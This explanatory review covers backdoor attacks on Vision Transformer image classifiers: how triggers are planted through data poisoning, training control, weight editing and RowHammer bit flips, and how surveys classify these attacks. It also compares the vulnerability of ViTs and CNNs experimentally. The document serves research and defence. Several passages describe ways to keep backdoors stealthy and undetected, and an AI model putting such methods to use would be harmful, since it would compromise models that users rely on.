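# Backdoor attacks on Vision Transformers: patch-level, token-level, multi-trigger and data-free

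## How Vision Transformers process images and how backdoors work

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in an image classifier. The classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, so its owner has no reason to distrust it. But when a picture contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, the classifier outputs the class the attacker wants, called the target class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

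That classifier was a convolutional network (CNN), the older kind of image model, which scans a picture with small local filters. A Vision Transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Attackers have adapted to this structure, and researchers sort the resulting attacks into patch-level, token-level, multi-trigger and data-free ones.

### From pixels to a class

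*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the Transformer, a network then used mostly for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. A common setting is a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The model arranges these in a single vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$, the same for every patch. This step, called linear embedding, produces a vector of fixed length called a token.

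The model then makes two additions. The matrix $E$ treats a patch in the corner exactly like one in the middle, so the model adds a learned position embedding to each token, one for each place in the sequence. It also puts an extra learned token, [CLS], at the front. This token encodes no patch; its job is to collect what the classifier needs. The input to the first layer is therefore a sequence of 197 tokens:

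$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_1E;\ x_2E;\ \dots;\ x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three main versions that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Each layer has a self-attention step, in which the tokens exchange information, and a small network that transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's previous value. After the last layer, the classification head computes a score for each class from the final value of the [CLS] token alone, so information from the other 196 tokens, which represent the patches, can affect the scores only by reaching [CLS] through self-attention.

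The formula for self-attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

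Each entry of $QK^{\top}$ is a score for a pair of tokens, computed as the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total of its row, which gives every row positive weights that sum to 1. Each token's output is the average of all the tokens' values, weighted by that token's row. Loosely, a token's key determines how much weight it gets, and its value determines what it contributes to the output. In multi-head self-attention, a ViT runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs.

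A trigger confined to one patch can dominate what the [CLS] token takes in at a given attention head, provided that the patch's key matches the query well enough. One patch covers 256 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.51%. If every score in the [CLS] token's row were equal, that patch would get a weight of 1/197, also about half a percent. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, raising the patch's score 5.3 above all the others gives it about half of the total weight, and raising it 8 above gives it 94%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) note in *PASTA* that several attacks on ViTs optimise their triggers to draw attention in this way.

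A trigger's effect on the tokens also depends on its position relative to the patch grid. A 16×16-pixel square aligned with the grid, called a patch-wise trigger, replaces the whole content of one token. If the same square is shifted eight pixels down and eight across, it covers a quarter of each of four patches, and the rest of each patch still shows the original picture.

Instead of dividing the image into tokens, a CNN passes each filter over the whole image. The filters typically span a few pixels, so a single layer combines only nearby information, and it takes several layers to combine information from distant parts of the image. A ViT can do this in its first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers already drew on most of the image, though others stayed local. Whether this global reach makes ViTs easier to backdoor than CNNs has to be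 tested by experiment.

Vision Transformers (ViTs) need more training data than convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The structure of a CNN encodes which pixels are neighbours, while a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from examples. When trained only on ImageNet (1.3 million images) without strong regularisation, the ViTs of Dosovitskiy and colleagues were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable CNNs. They matched or outperformed the CNNs after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images. Even one of the less compute-intensive runs would take about 30 days on a cloud machine with eight specialised processor cores. Many users instead download a trained ViT and fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further on their own smaller dataset.

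### What the attacker adds to training

Write $T(x)$ for picture $x$ with the trigger in it, $y$ for its correct label and $y^*$ for the target class. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $\mathcal{L}$ small, where the loss is high if the model $f_\theta$ gives the stated label a low probability. The standard backdoor objective is a sum of two such losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{bd}}} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y^*)$$

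The clean loss is low when the model classifies ordinary pictures correctly, and the loss on triggered examples is low when it answers $y^*$. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *You Are Catching My Attention*, use this two-part objective for ViTs, and Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, describe it as one model learning two tasks. An attacker who slips triggered pictures labelled $y^*$ into the dataset doesn't need to change the training program, because ordinary training on that dataset minimises both terms.

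Gu and colleagues explain why a single network can do this. In principle, one network could classify the picture while a second looked for the trigger, and a final layer could override the classifier when the second network detected it. The attacker usually cannot add a second network because the user has fixed the architecture, so the same weights must both classify the picture and detect the trigger. In their road-sign classifier, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

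This also separates backdoors from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a model trained without tampering. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that training happened to leave, and the attacker has to search for it, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a pattern first and then creates a weakness that the pattern triggers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that only backdoors require control over both training data and test data, because someone must plant the backdoor and later present the trigger.

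The function $T$ can take many forms, including three from work on CNNs that experiments on ViTs still use. Gu and colleagues pasted a small fixed pattern over part of each poisoned picture and changed the label, which is what later papers usually mean by "BadNets". A pattern about the size of a sticky note caused over 90% of stop signs to be classified as speed limits, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of that of a model trained without poisoned data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a second image $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into the whole picture: $T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. An attacker can keep $\alpha$ small in the training images, which people may inspect, and raise it at test time to succeed more often. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bent the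 picture slightly with a fixed, smooth warp, without adding new content. People who tried to tell altered pictures from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time with this trigger, compared with less than 8% for each of four older triggers.

### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, $|D_{\text{bd}}|/|D|$. The number of altered images also depends on the size of the dataset, and it varies widely between attacks. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 images in a face dataset of roughly 600,000 to succeed more than 90% of the time, a rate below 0.01%. Yuan and colleagues used a rate of 10% on ImageNet, which is about 130,000 images for the full training set.

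The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Papers calculate it in slightly different ways. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, exclude test images that already belong to the target class. The formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues' (2025) survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes them. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% by the survey's formula and zero if those images were excluded. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85.

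Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without a trigger. It means little for an attack until one compares it with the accuracy of the same model trained honestly, because a visible drop would lead the user to reject the model. The drop is often tiny. In one set of attacks by Gu and colleagues on a digit classifier, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. A user who tests the model on held-out clean pictures will not find such a backdoor. (Yuan and colleagues reserve "clean accuracy" for the model before the attack and call the later figure "backdoor accuracy"; most comparisons need both.)

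The attacker must also decide how to label the poisoned images. In dirty-label poisoning, the triggered picture of a dog carries the label of the target class, say "bird". This works well, but anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images this way, then used a classifier trained on 1,024 trustworthy examples to rank the whole set by how well each image fitted its label. About 20 of the roughly 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned.

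Clean-label poisoning alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so no wrong labels give the attack away. When Turner and colleagues simply added the trigger to correctly labelled pictures, only one target class exceeded 50% ASR, even at 25% poisoning. A model can learn to classify a picture labelled "bird" from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. They then made the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by blending in features of another class with a generative model or by making small adversarial changes, so that the trigger became easier to learn from than the rest of the picture. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks still generally need a higher poisoning rate and reach a lower ASR.

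### Three ways to plant a backdoor

An attacker can poison data, control training or change weights, and these demand very different access.

Data poisoning requires the least of the attacker, who gets some altered examples into the training set and leaves the rest to the victim. The attacker's knowledge can still vary a good deal. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the other training data, such as an insider on a data-collection team. Yuan and colleagues also rule out tampering with the training procedure, but their attacker has the model's full architecture and parameters and can use them to design the trigger.

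An attacker who controls training can supply examples and also change settings such as the learning rate, as Gu and colleagues allowed. Nguyen and Tran used this control to make their backdoor harder to detect. Under ordinary poisoned training, their networks learned to detect pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy for an existing defence to find. They therefore added a third kind of training example, pictures with other, random warps and their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would trigger the backdoor. Because the victim in this scenario receives a finished model and never sees the training set, they cannot use defences that filter training data.

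An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned training data by altering a trained model's stored parameters, a method known as weight editing. Gu and colleagues used a simple version to strengthen the backdoor in an already poisoned model, multiplying the weights that fed the trigger-detecting neurons. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that flip individual bits in a computer's memory. These changes don't appear in the training data, so the defender has to check the model file, its source and sometimes the hardware.

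Fine-tuning a downloaded model exposes a user to all three. The original developer may have trained on poisoned data without knowing it, the publisher may have controlled the training, and anyone who handled the file afterwards may have edited it. The user's own fine-tuning data can also be poisoned. NIST warns that vulnerability grows as organisations rely more on pre-trained models, and ViTs encourage this reliance because they need a lot of data and computing to train.

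Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US road signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. In a model without the backdoor, the same trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Amplifying the trigger-detecting neurons twentyfold made the backdoor much stronger, reducing accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

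The backdoor there still reduced accuracy, but it did not give the attacker control over the answer. The same limit probably applies to a ViT when the user replaces the classification head before fine-tuning, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues do. The old target class disappears with the old head. The trigger may still push the [CLS] token to an unusual value, but the new head, which the attacker did not train, determines which new class that value leads to. To get a particular answer from the fine-tuned model, an attacker has to know something about the user's task or gain access to the fine-tuning data as well.

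## How surveys classify the attacks

The terms patch-level, token-level, multi-trigger and data-free come from *Safety at Scale*, an AI safety survey in which Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 574 technical papers on large models, including language models, image generators and agents. The team searched by keyword, discarded papers that were not technical or not about safety, and sorted the rest by setting and type of attack. The survey covers only five backdoor attacks on ViTs, with a sentence or two on each.

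### The four categories

Patch-level attacks exploit the way a ViT cuts its input into patches. One example, BadViT (Yuan and colleagues), optimises the content of a single patch to draw the model's attention. The other, *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022), uses a trigger whose pieces sit in selected patches.

The example of a token-level attack is SWARM, from *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). The attacker turns on the backdoor by adding an extra token to the sequence. For multi-trigger attacks, the survey cites MTBA ("multi-trigger backdoor attack"), in which Li and colleagues plant several different triggers in one training set. Data-free attacks don't use the victim's original training data. *DBIA* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses unrelated images instead.

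The table below gives the survey's category and target models for each attack, then the method from the attack's own paper. DeiT, LeViT and Swin are later variants of the ViT.

| Attack | Category | Models listed in the survey | How the attacker plants the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch-level | DeiT, LeViT | Alters and relabels part of the training set |
| TrojViT | Patch-level | DeiT, ViT, Swin | Flips stored bits in a trained model's weights |
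| SWARM | Token-level | ViT | Runs the user's prompt tuning and trains an extra token |
| MTBA | Multi-trigger | ViT | Alters parts of the training set with several triggers |
| DBIA | Data-free | ViT, DeiT, Swin | Fine-tunes a few neurons of a trained model on triggered substitute images |

Ma and colleagues explain the grouping by saying that patch-level, token-level and multi-trigger attacks exploit the particular way ViTs process data, while data-free attacks exploit the inherent mechanisms of ViTs. They presumably mean self-attention, since the trigger in DBIA, a data-free attack, is designed to attract as much of it as possible.

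This explanation works best for patch-level attacks, because a CNN has no patch grid for a trigger to line up with. It doesn't work for multi-trigger attacks. Li and colleagues tested ten existing types of trigger on two CNNs as well as two ViTs, and the five earlier multi-trigger studies in their comparison all used CNNs only. Nothing about planting several triggers depends on patches or tokens. (Five of the six authors of the MTBA paper also worked on *Safety at Scale*, which may help to explain why a fairly general attack has a ViT category to itself.)

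SWARM only partly fits the token-level category. According to the survey, token-level attacks target the layer that turns patches into tokens, but Yang and colleagues leave that layer frozen and add their tokens after it. They also got the attack to work on ConvNeXt, a recent CNN. Exploiting self-attention does not distinguish data-free attacks from the others, because the triggers of BadViT and TrojViT are also optimised to attract attention. Attacks without the original data also predate ViTs. Lv and colleagues compare DBIA with the older Trojaning Attack, which reconstructs training images from the model itself and requires much more computation.

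### What the survey calls data poisoning

Ma and colleagues recognise three ways to plant a backdoor: data poisoning, training manipulation and parameter editing. However, their summary table lists all five attacks under data poisoning. A defender who takes the table literally would expect to find poisoned images in the training set.

Strictly, a data poisoner has no "direct access to the actual learning system", as Chen and colleagues put it. MTBA fits this definition. BadViT nearly fits it, since its attacker knows the model's parameters and holds part of the pre-training data but can insert the backdoor only through altered images. Yuan and colleagues themselves call BadViT a data-poisoning attack to distinguish it from earlier work on ViTs, including DBIA and TrojViT.

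The TrojViT attacker changes the weights of a trained model. In one of Zheng and colleagues' scenarios, a dishonest service provider runs the ViT and uses RowHammer, a hardware attack that flips stored bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells. In the other, a dishonest developer trains a backdoored ViT and uploads it to a model market. Neither attacker needs to touch a victim's training set. Zheng and colleagues present this as an advantage over data poisoning, since attackers can seldom reach the original training data and a scan of the dataset might find the poisoned images. Even the survey's short description of TrojViT mentions embedding the backdoor through bit flips, which counts as parameter editing under the survey's own terms.

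SWARM's attacker is a cloud provider. The customer supplies a small dataset, and perhaps a pre-trained model, and the provider adapts the model by prompt tuning, which freezes the ViT's weights and trains only extra tokens, called prompts, added to the input sequence. The customer's data can be clean, because the provider adds the trigger to the images during tuning. The provider also writes the loss function and later decides when to attach the switch token to the deployed model. This attacker therefore has far more control than a data poisoner, since it controls both training and deployment.

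DBIA is harder to classify because it uses a poisoned dataset that the attacker never releases. Lv and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider at a model market who has a trained ViT but no data for its task. The insider collects images from other tasks or from the web, adds the trigger, labels them all as the target class and fine-tunes a few neurons on them. The victim downloads only the model with the altered weights.

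Perhaps Ma and colleagues used "data poisoning" more loosely, to mean that the attacker at some point fits the model to triggered images with the target label. All five attacks do this. Even Zheng and colleagues choose their weight changes by minimising the usual sum of clean and backdoor losses on a few test images. But a defender can't use a category that covers all five attacks to decide where to look. Screening the victim's training set might expose BadViT or MTBA, but not TrojViT, SWARM or DBIA.

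### One attack, several categories

The four categories overlap because they describe different properties of an attack. "Patch-level" and "token-level" describe where in the ViT's processing the attack acts. "Multi-trigger" means it uses more than one trigger, and "data-free" refers to the data the attacker lacks.

TrojViT, by Zheng and colleagues, falls into two categories. It is patch-level because its trigger follows the patch grid, and data-free by the survey's definition because it needs no original training data, only randomly sampled test images. BadViT can also be both patch-level and multi-trigger, since one variant plants three patch-wise triggers in the same model, each with its own target class. SWARM is token-level because it adds an extra token, but that token only switches the backdoor on. The trigger is faint noise spread over the whole picture, so someone looking for suspicious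 inputs would have to search for noise, which the category's name does not suggest.

"Data-free" also has more than one meaning, so a defender should ask which data the attacker lacks. Lv and colleagues use it to mean having no data from the victim's task, but they still train on images from elsewhere. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DF-LoGiT*, call their attack "truly data-free" because it edits the weights directly. They write that earlier data-free attempts typically needed extra model components or fine-tuning on synthetic data.

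Some attacks fit none of the four categories. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) trains ViTs on data poisoned with the older BadNets and WaNet triggers. WaNet uses a single trigger that covers the whole image and requires poisoned training data, so a ViT with a WaNet backdoor has no obvious place in the four categories. The categories cover attacks that researchers have presented as new for ViTs, but much of the evidence on how ViTs respond to backdoors comes from these older, general triggers.

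### Other ways to sort the attacks

Several researchers separate the questions that the four categories combine. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a general survey, mainly divides attacks into those that poison training data and those that do not. The second group includes the targeted bit trojan, which flips critical bits of a model's weights in memory. Zheng and colleagues call it a CNN counterpart of TrojViT and say that neither attack needs the original training data. Under this older scheme, TrojViT would therefore not count as data poisoning.

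Abbasi and colleagues go further and sort every attack along five independent lines:

- **Injection stage:** whether the attacker poisons the dataset, modifies the model's parameters or acts only when the model is in use.
- **Trigger type:** a local patch, a blended pattern, a natural feature such as a pair of glasses, or a transformation of the whole image.
- **Labelling:** dirty-label or clean-label.
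- **Representation:** where and how the model encodes the backdoor internally.
- **Target task:** classification, object detection, segmentation and so on.

They say that one attack may appear under several headings. They list an attack that generates a new trigger for each picture under both dataset poisoning and injection at the time of use. Applied to the ViT attacks, their scheme would put BadViT and TrojViT under the same trigger type but different injection stages. The difference in stage is useful to a defender because it largely determines which checks can help.

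Their scheme also lacks a clear category for SWARM. SWARM's provider neither poisons the customer's dataset nor changes the ViT's existing weights, and it trains the backdoor before the model is deployed. "Parameter modification" is probably the closest category, since the extra tokens are learned parameters, but a separate one for attackers who control training would fit better.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey about robots and other systems that act in the physical world, divides backdoors on visual models into training manipulation and data poisoning. It puts TrojViT and SWARM under training manipulation and BadViT under data poisoning. Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang co-wrote both this survey and *Safety at Scale*, so the surveys' different classifications don't simply reflect a split between rival research groups.

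The new heading, training manipulation, suits SWARM well but not TrojViT. Li, Zheng and colleagues define it as interfering with the objectives or procedures of training. TrojViT flips bits in the memory of a running model, which interferes with neither, and Li, Zheng and colleagues note that it works "without training-time poisoning". Parameter editing, the third route in *Safety at Scale*, would describe TrojViT better.

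Researchers who build detectors often ignore the route and sort by the trigger's appearance. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, distinguish patch triggers from blended ones because the two disturb a ViT's attention heads differently. Their detector examines attention while the model is running, so it makes no difference whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or flipped bits. The route can still matter for other detectors. Huang and colleagues point out that methods which inspect only a ViT's internal representation of an image miss backdoors in the classification head, where they place TrojViT's. (Zheng and colleagues actually start from weights in both the last attention layer and the classification layer.)

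*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) adds dynamic triggers, which vary with the input. It also separates attacks with a target class from untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model makes any wrong prediction.

The surveys use "patch" in two senses. Abbasi and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, call a trigger patch-based if it covers a small area of the image, wherever that area lies. *Safety at Scale* uses "patch-level" to refer to the grid of patches into which a ViT divides an image, so a BadNets sticker that is not aligned with that grid is patch-based but not patch-level.

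### What a category can and cannot show

Classifying attacks can reveal combinations that nobody in a set of papers has tried. For example, all five attacks in the survey pair triggered images with the target label, and none is a clean-label attack. This gap is in the survey's sample and may not extend to the whole field. Huang and colleagues mention other attacks on ViTs that the survey does not list, including AGEB, which corrupts selected pixels in the regions where the attention gradient is largest.

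Ma and colleagues deliberately leave out technical details and experimental analyses, so an attack's place in their table is not evidence that it is strong, practical or more dangerous to ViTs than to CNNs. Three of the four categories have only one example each, so readers cannot separate the properties of the category from those of the attack. Yang and colleagues tested SWARM on a collection of tasks with 1,000 training images each and gave the attacker full control of the tuning. Yuan and colleagues tested BadViT on ImageNet, with an attacker who could not interfere with training. A higher ASR for one attack could therefore come from the data, the model or the attacker's powers rather than from the choice between tokens and patches.

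## Experiments comparing Vision Transformers with convolutional networks

An attack with a high ASR on a ViT might work just as well on a CNN, so several teams have run the same attack on both to test whether the ViT's architecture is responsible. In most of these tests, ViTs were somewhat more vulnerable to small local triggers, but the gap ranged from about one percentage point to more than 25, depending on how the team trained the models. The CNNs were far more vulnerable to a very faint trigger spread over the whole image.

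### Local and whole-image triggers

Yuan and colleagues compared the tiny and small versions of DeiT (DeiT-T and DeiT-S) with two CNNs from the ResNet family. They started from the official ImageNet versions, put a trigger in 10% of the training images and fine-tuned each model for one epoch. One trigger was a white square near the top left corner. The other was a Hello Kitty image blended into the whole picture, with a mixing weight $\alpha$ of 0.02 or 0.04 in training and 0.2 in testing. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

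| Trigger | DeiT-T | ResNet-18 | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 16×16, aligned with one patch | 96.29 | 91.53 | 96.30 | 94.08 |
| Same square, shifted 8 pixels down and across | 91.07 | 92.43 | 94.04 | 94.58 |
| White square, 32×32, covering four patches | 97.52 | 93.53 | 98.75 | 95.70 |
| Blended image, $\alpha$ = 0.02 in training | 21.21 | 94.83 | 21.64 | 94.73 |
| Blended image, $\alpha$ = 0.04 in training | 91.48 | 99.22 | 94.81 | 99.89 |

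When the small square fills one patch exactly, DeiT-T is 4.8 points above ResNet-18 and DeiT-S is 2.2 points above ResNet-50. When the square straddles four patches, both DeiTs drop slightly below the ResNets, whose scores rise by less than a point. This is the best evidence in the table that the patch grid matters, because it compares each model with itself and changes only the trigger's position. The effect is modest, and with only one figure for each setting, some of it could be chance.

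The blended trigger produces a much larger gap, but doubling $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.04 removes most of it. This looks like a threshold effect, since the DeiTs mostly failed to learn the trigger in one epoch at 0.02 but learned it at 0.04. The ResNets learned the trigger even at 0.02, but their accuracy on clean images fell enough to make the attack conspicuous, from 69.10% to 58.68% for ResNet-18 and from 76.13% to 69.16% for ResNet-50. Both DeiTs lost less than one point.

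Doan, Lao and colleagues found no such contrast in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. They compared a ViT and a DeiT with three CNNs (VGG11, ResNet18 and Big Transfer (BiT), a large ResNet designed for pre-training). They report that all five models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, before being fine-tuned on the poisoned data. Their comparison therefore comes closest to matching pre-training across models. They put triggers in fewer than 10% of the images in three smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), GTSRB (German road signs) and TinyImageNet.

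With the BadNets trigger, the ViT's ASR was between 96.46% and 98.47%, which was 1.1 to 1.7 points above BiT's on each dataset. DeiT did not always score higher than the CNNs. On TinyImageNet its ASR was 95.77%, below both ResNet18's and BiT's. With the WaNet warp, every model scored above 98% on every dataset, so there was almost no room for them to differ. Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs, and their figures don't support a much stronger claim.

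The CNNs also differed from one another. On TinyImageNet, VGG11's ASR of 88.57% was 8.4 points below BiT's, a much larger gap than that between BiT and the ViT. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored CNNs and found that AlexNet, an early design, resisted data poisoning better than the others. A comparison with a single CNN can therefore make ViTs look vulnerable or robust depending on which CNN the researchers chose.

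### Training only the last layer

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) reported the largest gaps with local triggers in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*. The same five researchers released earlier versions as *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) and *Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?* (2023), so the three versions count as one piece of evidence.

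They froze each pre-trained model and trained only its final linear layer, for ten epochs, on ImageNet data that included 600 poisoned images (0.05% of the set). Each attack was meant to make the model classify pictures of a source class, such as unicycles, as a target class, such as partridges. They repeated this for ten pairs of classes.

Besides BadNets and WaNet, they used the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack (HTBA), a clean-label attack in which the trigger never appears in the training images. The attacker takes a picture $t$ of the target class and a source picture $\tilde{s}$ with the trigger pasted on, and looks for an image $z$ that solves

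$$\min_z \|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-t\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model's internal representation of an image. The constraint keeps $z$ looking like the target picture, while $f(z)$ moves close to the representation of the triggered source picture. A model that learns to assign $z$ to the target class then tends to assign triggered source pictures to it too.

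Three of the seven models are less familiar. CaiT is a ViT with extra attention layers that gather information for classification. PatchConv is a convolutional network with an attention block at the end. ResMLP mixes information between patches with fixed learned weights, and has no convolution or attention. The table gives the average ASR in per cent.

| Model | BadNets | HTBA | WaNet | Mean of the three |
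|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| CaiT | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
| PatchConv | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| VGG16 (CNN) | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet18 (CNN) | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ResMLP | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

Subramanya and colleagues call the ViT the least robust architecture, although CaiT's mean is slightly higher. Both means are well above those of the CNNs. PatchConv scores about the same as ResNet50, so adding attention at the end of a convolutional network did not make it noticeably easier to attack.

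In the HTBA experiments on ViT-Base, the ASR varied widely between class pairs, from 32% for making the model classify can openers as cockatoos to 84% for electric locomotives as tiger beetles. Subramanya and colleagues used the same ten pairs for every model, so the results can be compared pair by pair. The ASR was higher on ViT-Base than on ResNet50 for nine pairs and equal for the tenth, and it was higher than on ResNet18 for eight of the ten. The gap between the models' averages is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of classes.

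It is less clear how far the gap applies to other kinds of training. With all but the last layer frozen, the attacker cannot change how the model processes an image, so the experiment measures how well a linear layer can detect the trigger from features learned from clean data. When Subramanya and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch on BadNets-poisoned data, a small ViT reached 98.4% and ResMLP 89.2%. The gap was about 9 points, compared with 42 between the frozen versions of the same two designs. This test did not include a CNN, but its results suggest that the frozen models exaggerate the differences a victim would see after training the whole network.

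The paper's most useful experiment for isolating self-attention compares the small ViT with an otherwise identical model that uses ResMLP's patch-mixing layers instead of self-attention. Both versions were trained from scratch on ImageNet and tested against the three attacks. Replacing self-attention lowered the ASR from 69.0% to 54.4% for BadNets, from 56.2% to 37.4% for HTBA and from 27.4% to 20.4% for WaNet. The modified model's ASR for BadNets is close to those of the two ResNets.

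They attribute this to ResMLP's mixing weights, which stay the same for every picture after training, so a few tokens cannot easily dominate. Self-attention computes new weights for each picture, and a trigger can increase its own. The replacement also lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points, and this general weakening of the model might account for part of the drop. However, accuracy alone does not predict the ASR, since VGG16 was less accurate than ResNet50 and easier to backdoor with both BadNets and HTBA.

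### The position of the trigger

Zheng and colleagues write that backdoors in ViTs depend on the trigger's position, while those in CNNs are insensitive to it. Liu and colleagues report nearly the opposite.

Zheng and colleagues tested three trigger layouts on a ViT while developing TrojViT. Two were ordinary triggers, each covering a single connected area in a different place, and they reached attack success rates of 89.6% and 94.7%. The third was split into small pieces, placed in separate patches that strongly influenced the model's output, and it reached 99.9%. Because the third trigger was both split up and placed in selected patches, the test cannot show which of these helped.

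Zheng and colleagues report no matching measurement for a CNN, but they reason that the first two layouts should work about equally well on one because CNNs extract local information. The results of Yuan and colleagues offer some support, since moving the white square by eight pixels changed the ResNets' ASR by less than one point and the DeiTs' by two to five. However, this was a small move near one corner, so it does not test positions across the picture.

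Liu and colleagues trained each model with the trigger in one place and then moved the trigger at test time. They found that in a ViT a trigger learned in one patch also works in neighbouring patches, and called this the trigger radiating effect (TRE). They measure it as the average ASR over all $n$ positions tested:

$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{ASR}_i$$

The CNN was small, with three convolutional layers, and was trained on 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 images. A 3×3-pixel trigger worked only at the position where the network had learned it and failed when shifted by a few pixels. The attack success rate averaged about 10% over 900 positions, no higher than the rate at which a clean model would predict the target class, one of ten, if the test images included that class.

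The ViT experiment used a pre-trained model, the ImageNet dataset and a 16×16 trigger in a central patch. The attack success rate (ASR), averaged over all 196 patches, was 99.30% when the trigger replaced the pixels underneath and 79.76% when a fainter pattern was added to those pixels.

The two teams' measurements are compatible because Zheng and colleagues vary where the attacker places the trigger when designing the attack, while Liu and colleagues vary where it appears after training. A CNN could learn a trigger equally well in any position and still respond to it only in the position where it learned it. The teams' explanations are harder to reconcile, because both appeal to the CNN's local filters, one to explain why position doesn't matter and the other to explain why it does.

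The contrast that Liu and colleagues draw is also partly due to their set-up. They compared a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10 with a pre-trained ImageNet ViT, so the models differ in size, data and training as well as architecture. They partly address this by also testing a pre-trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the trigger again stopped working soon after they moved it. The averages were 5.04% for a 3×3 trigger and 7.52% for a 9×9 one.

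However, they trained ResNet-18 only with the trigger in the top left corner, and triggers learned in corners also spread poorly in the ViT. When the ViT learned a faint trigger in that corner, the trigger worked well only in the same row and column, which contain 27 of the 196 patches (14%). This ViT result is much closer to ResNet-18's than to the 79.76% for a trigger learned in the centre.

The trigger also moved in smaller steps for the CNNs (one pixel) than for the ViT (16 pixels, exactly one patch). A trigger that replaced a whole patch therefore gave the ViT the same token each time, apart from the position embedding, and the ViT was never tested on triggers a few pixels off the patch grid. Testing such shifts would make the comparison fairer and would be relevant to physical stickers, which are unlikely to line up with the patches.

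The effect also depends on the trigger. When Liu and colleagues made the added pattern eight times stronger, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 67.01% to 98.89%. On ImageNet, a plain BadNets patch had an ASR of 99.93% in the position used for training but averaged only 1.17% over all positions, while BadViT's optimised trigger averaged 99.83%.

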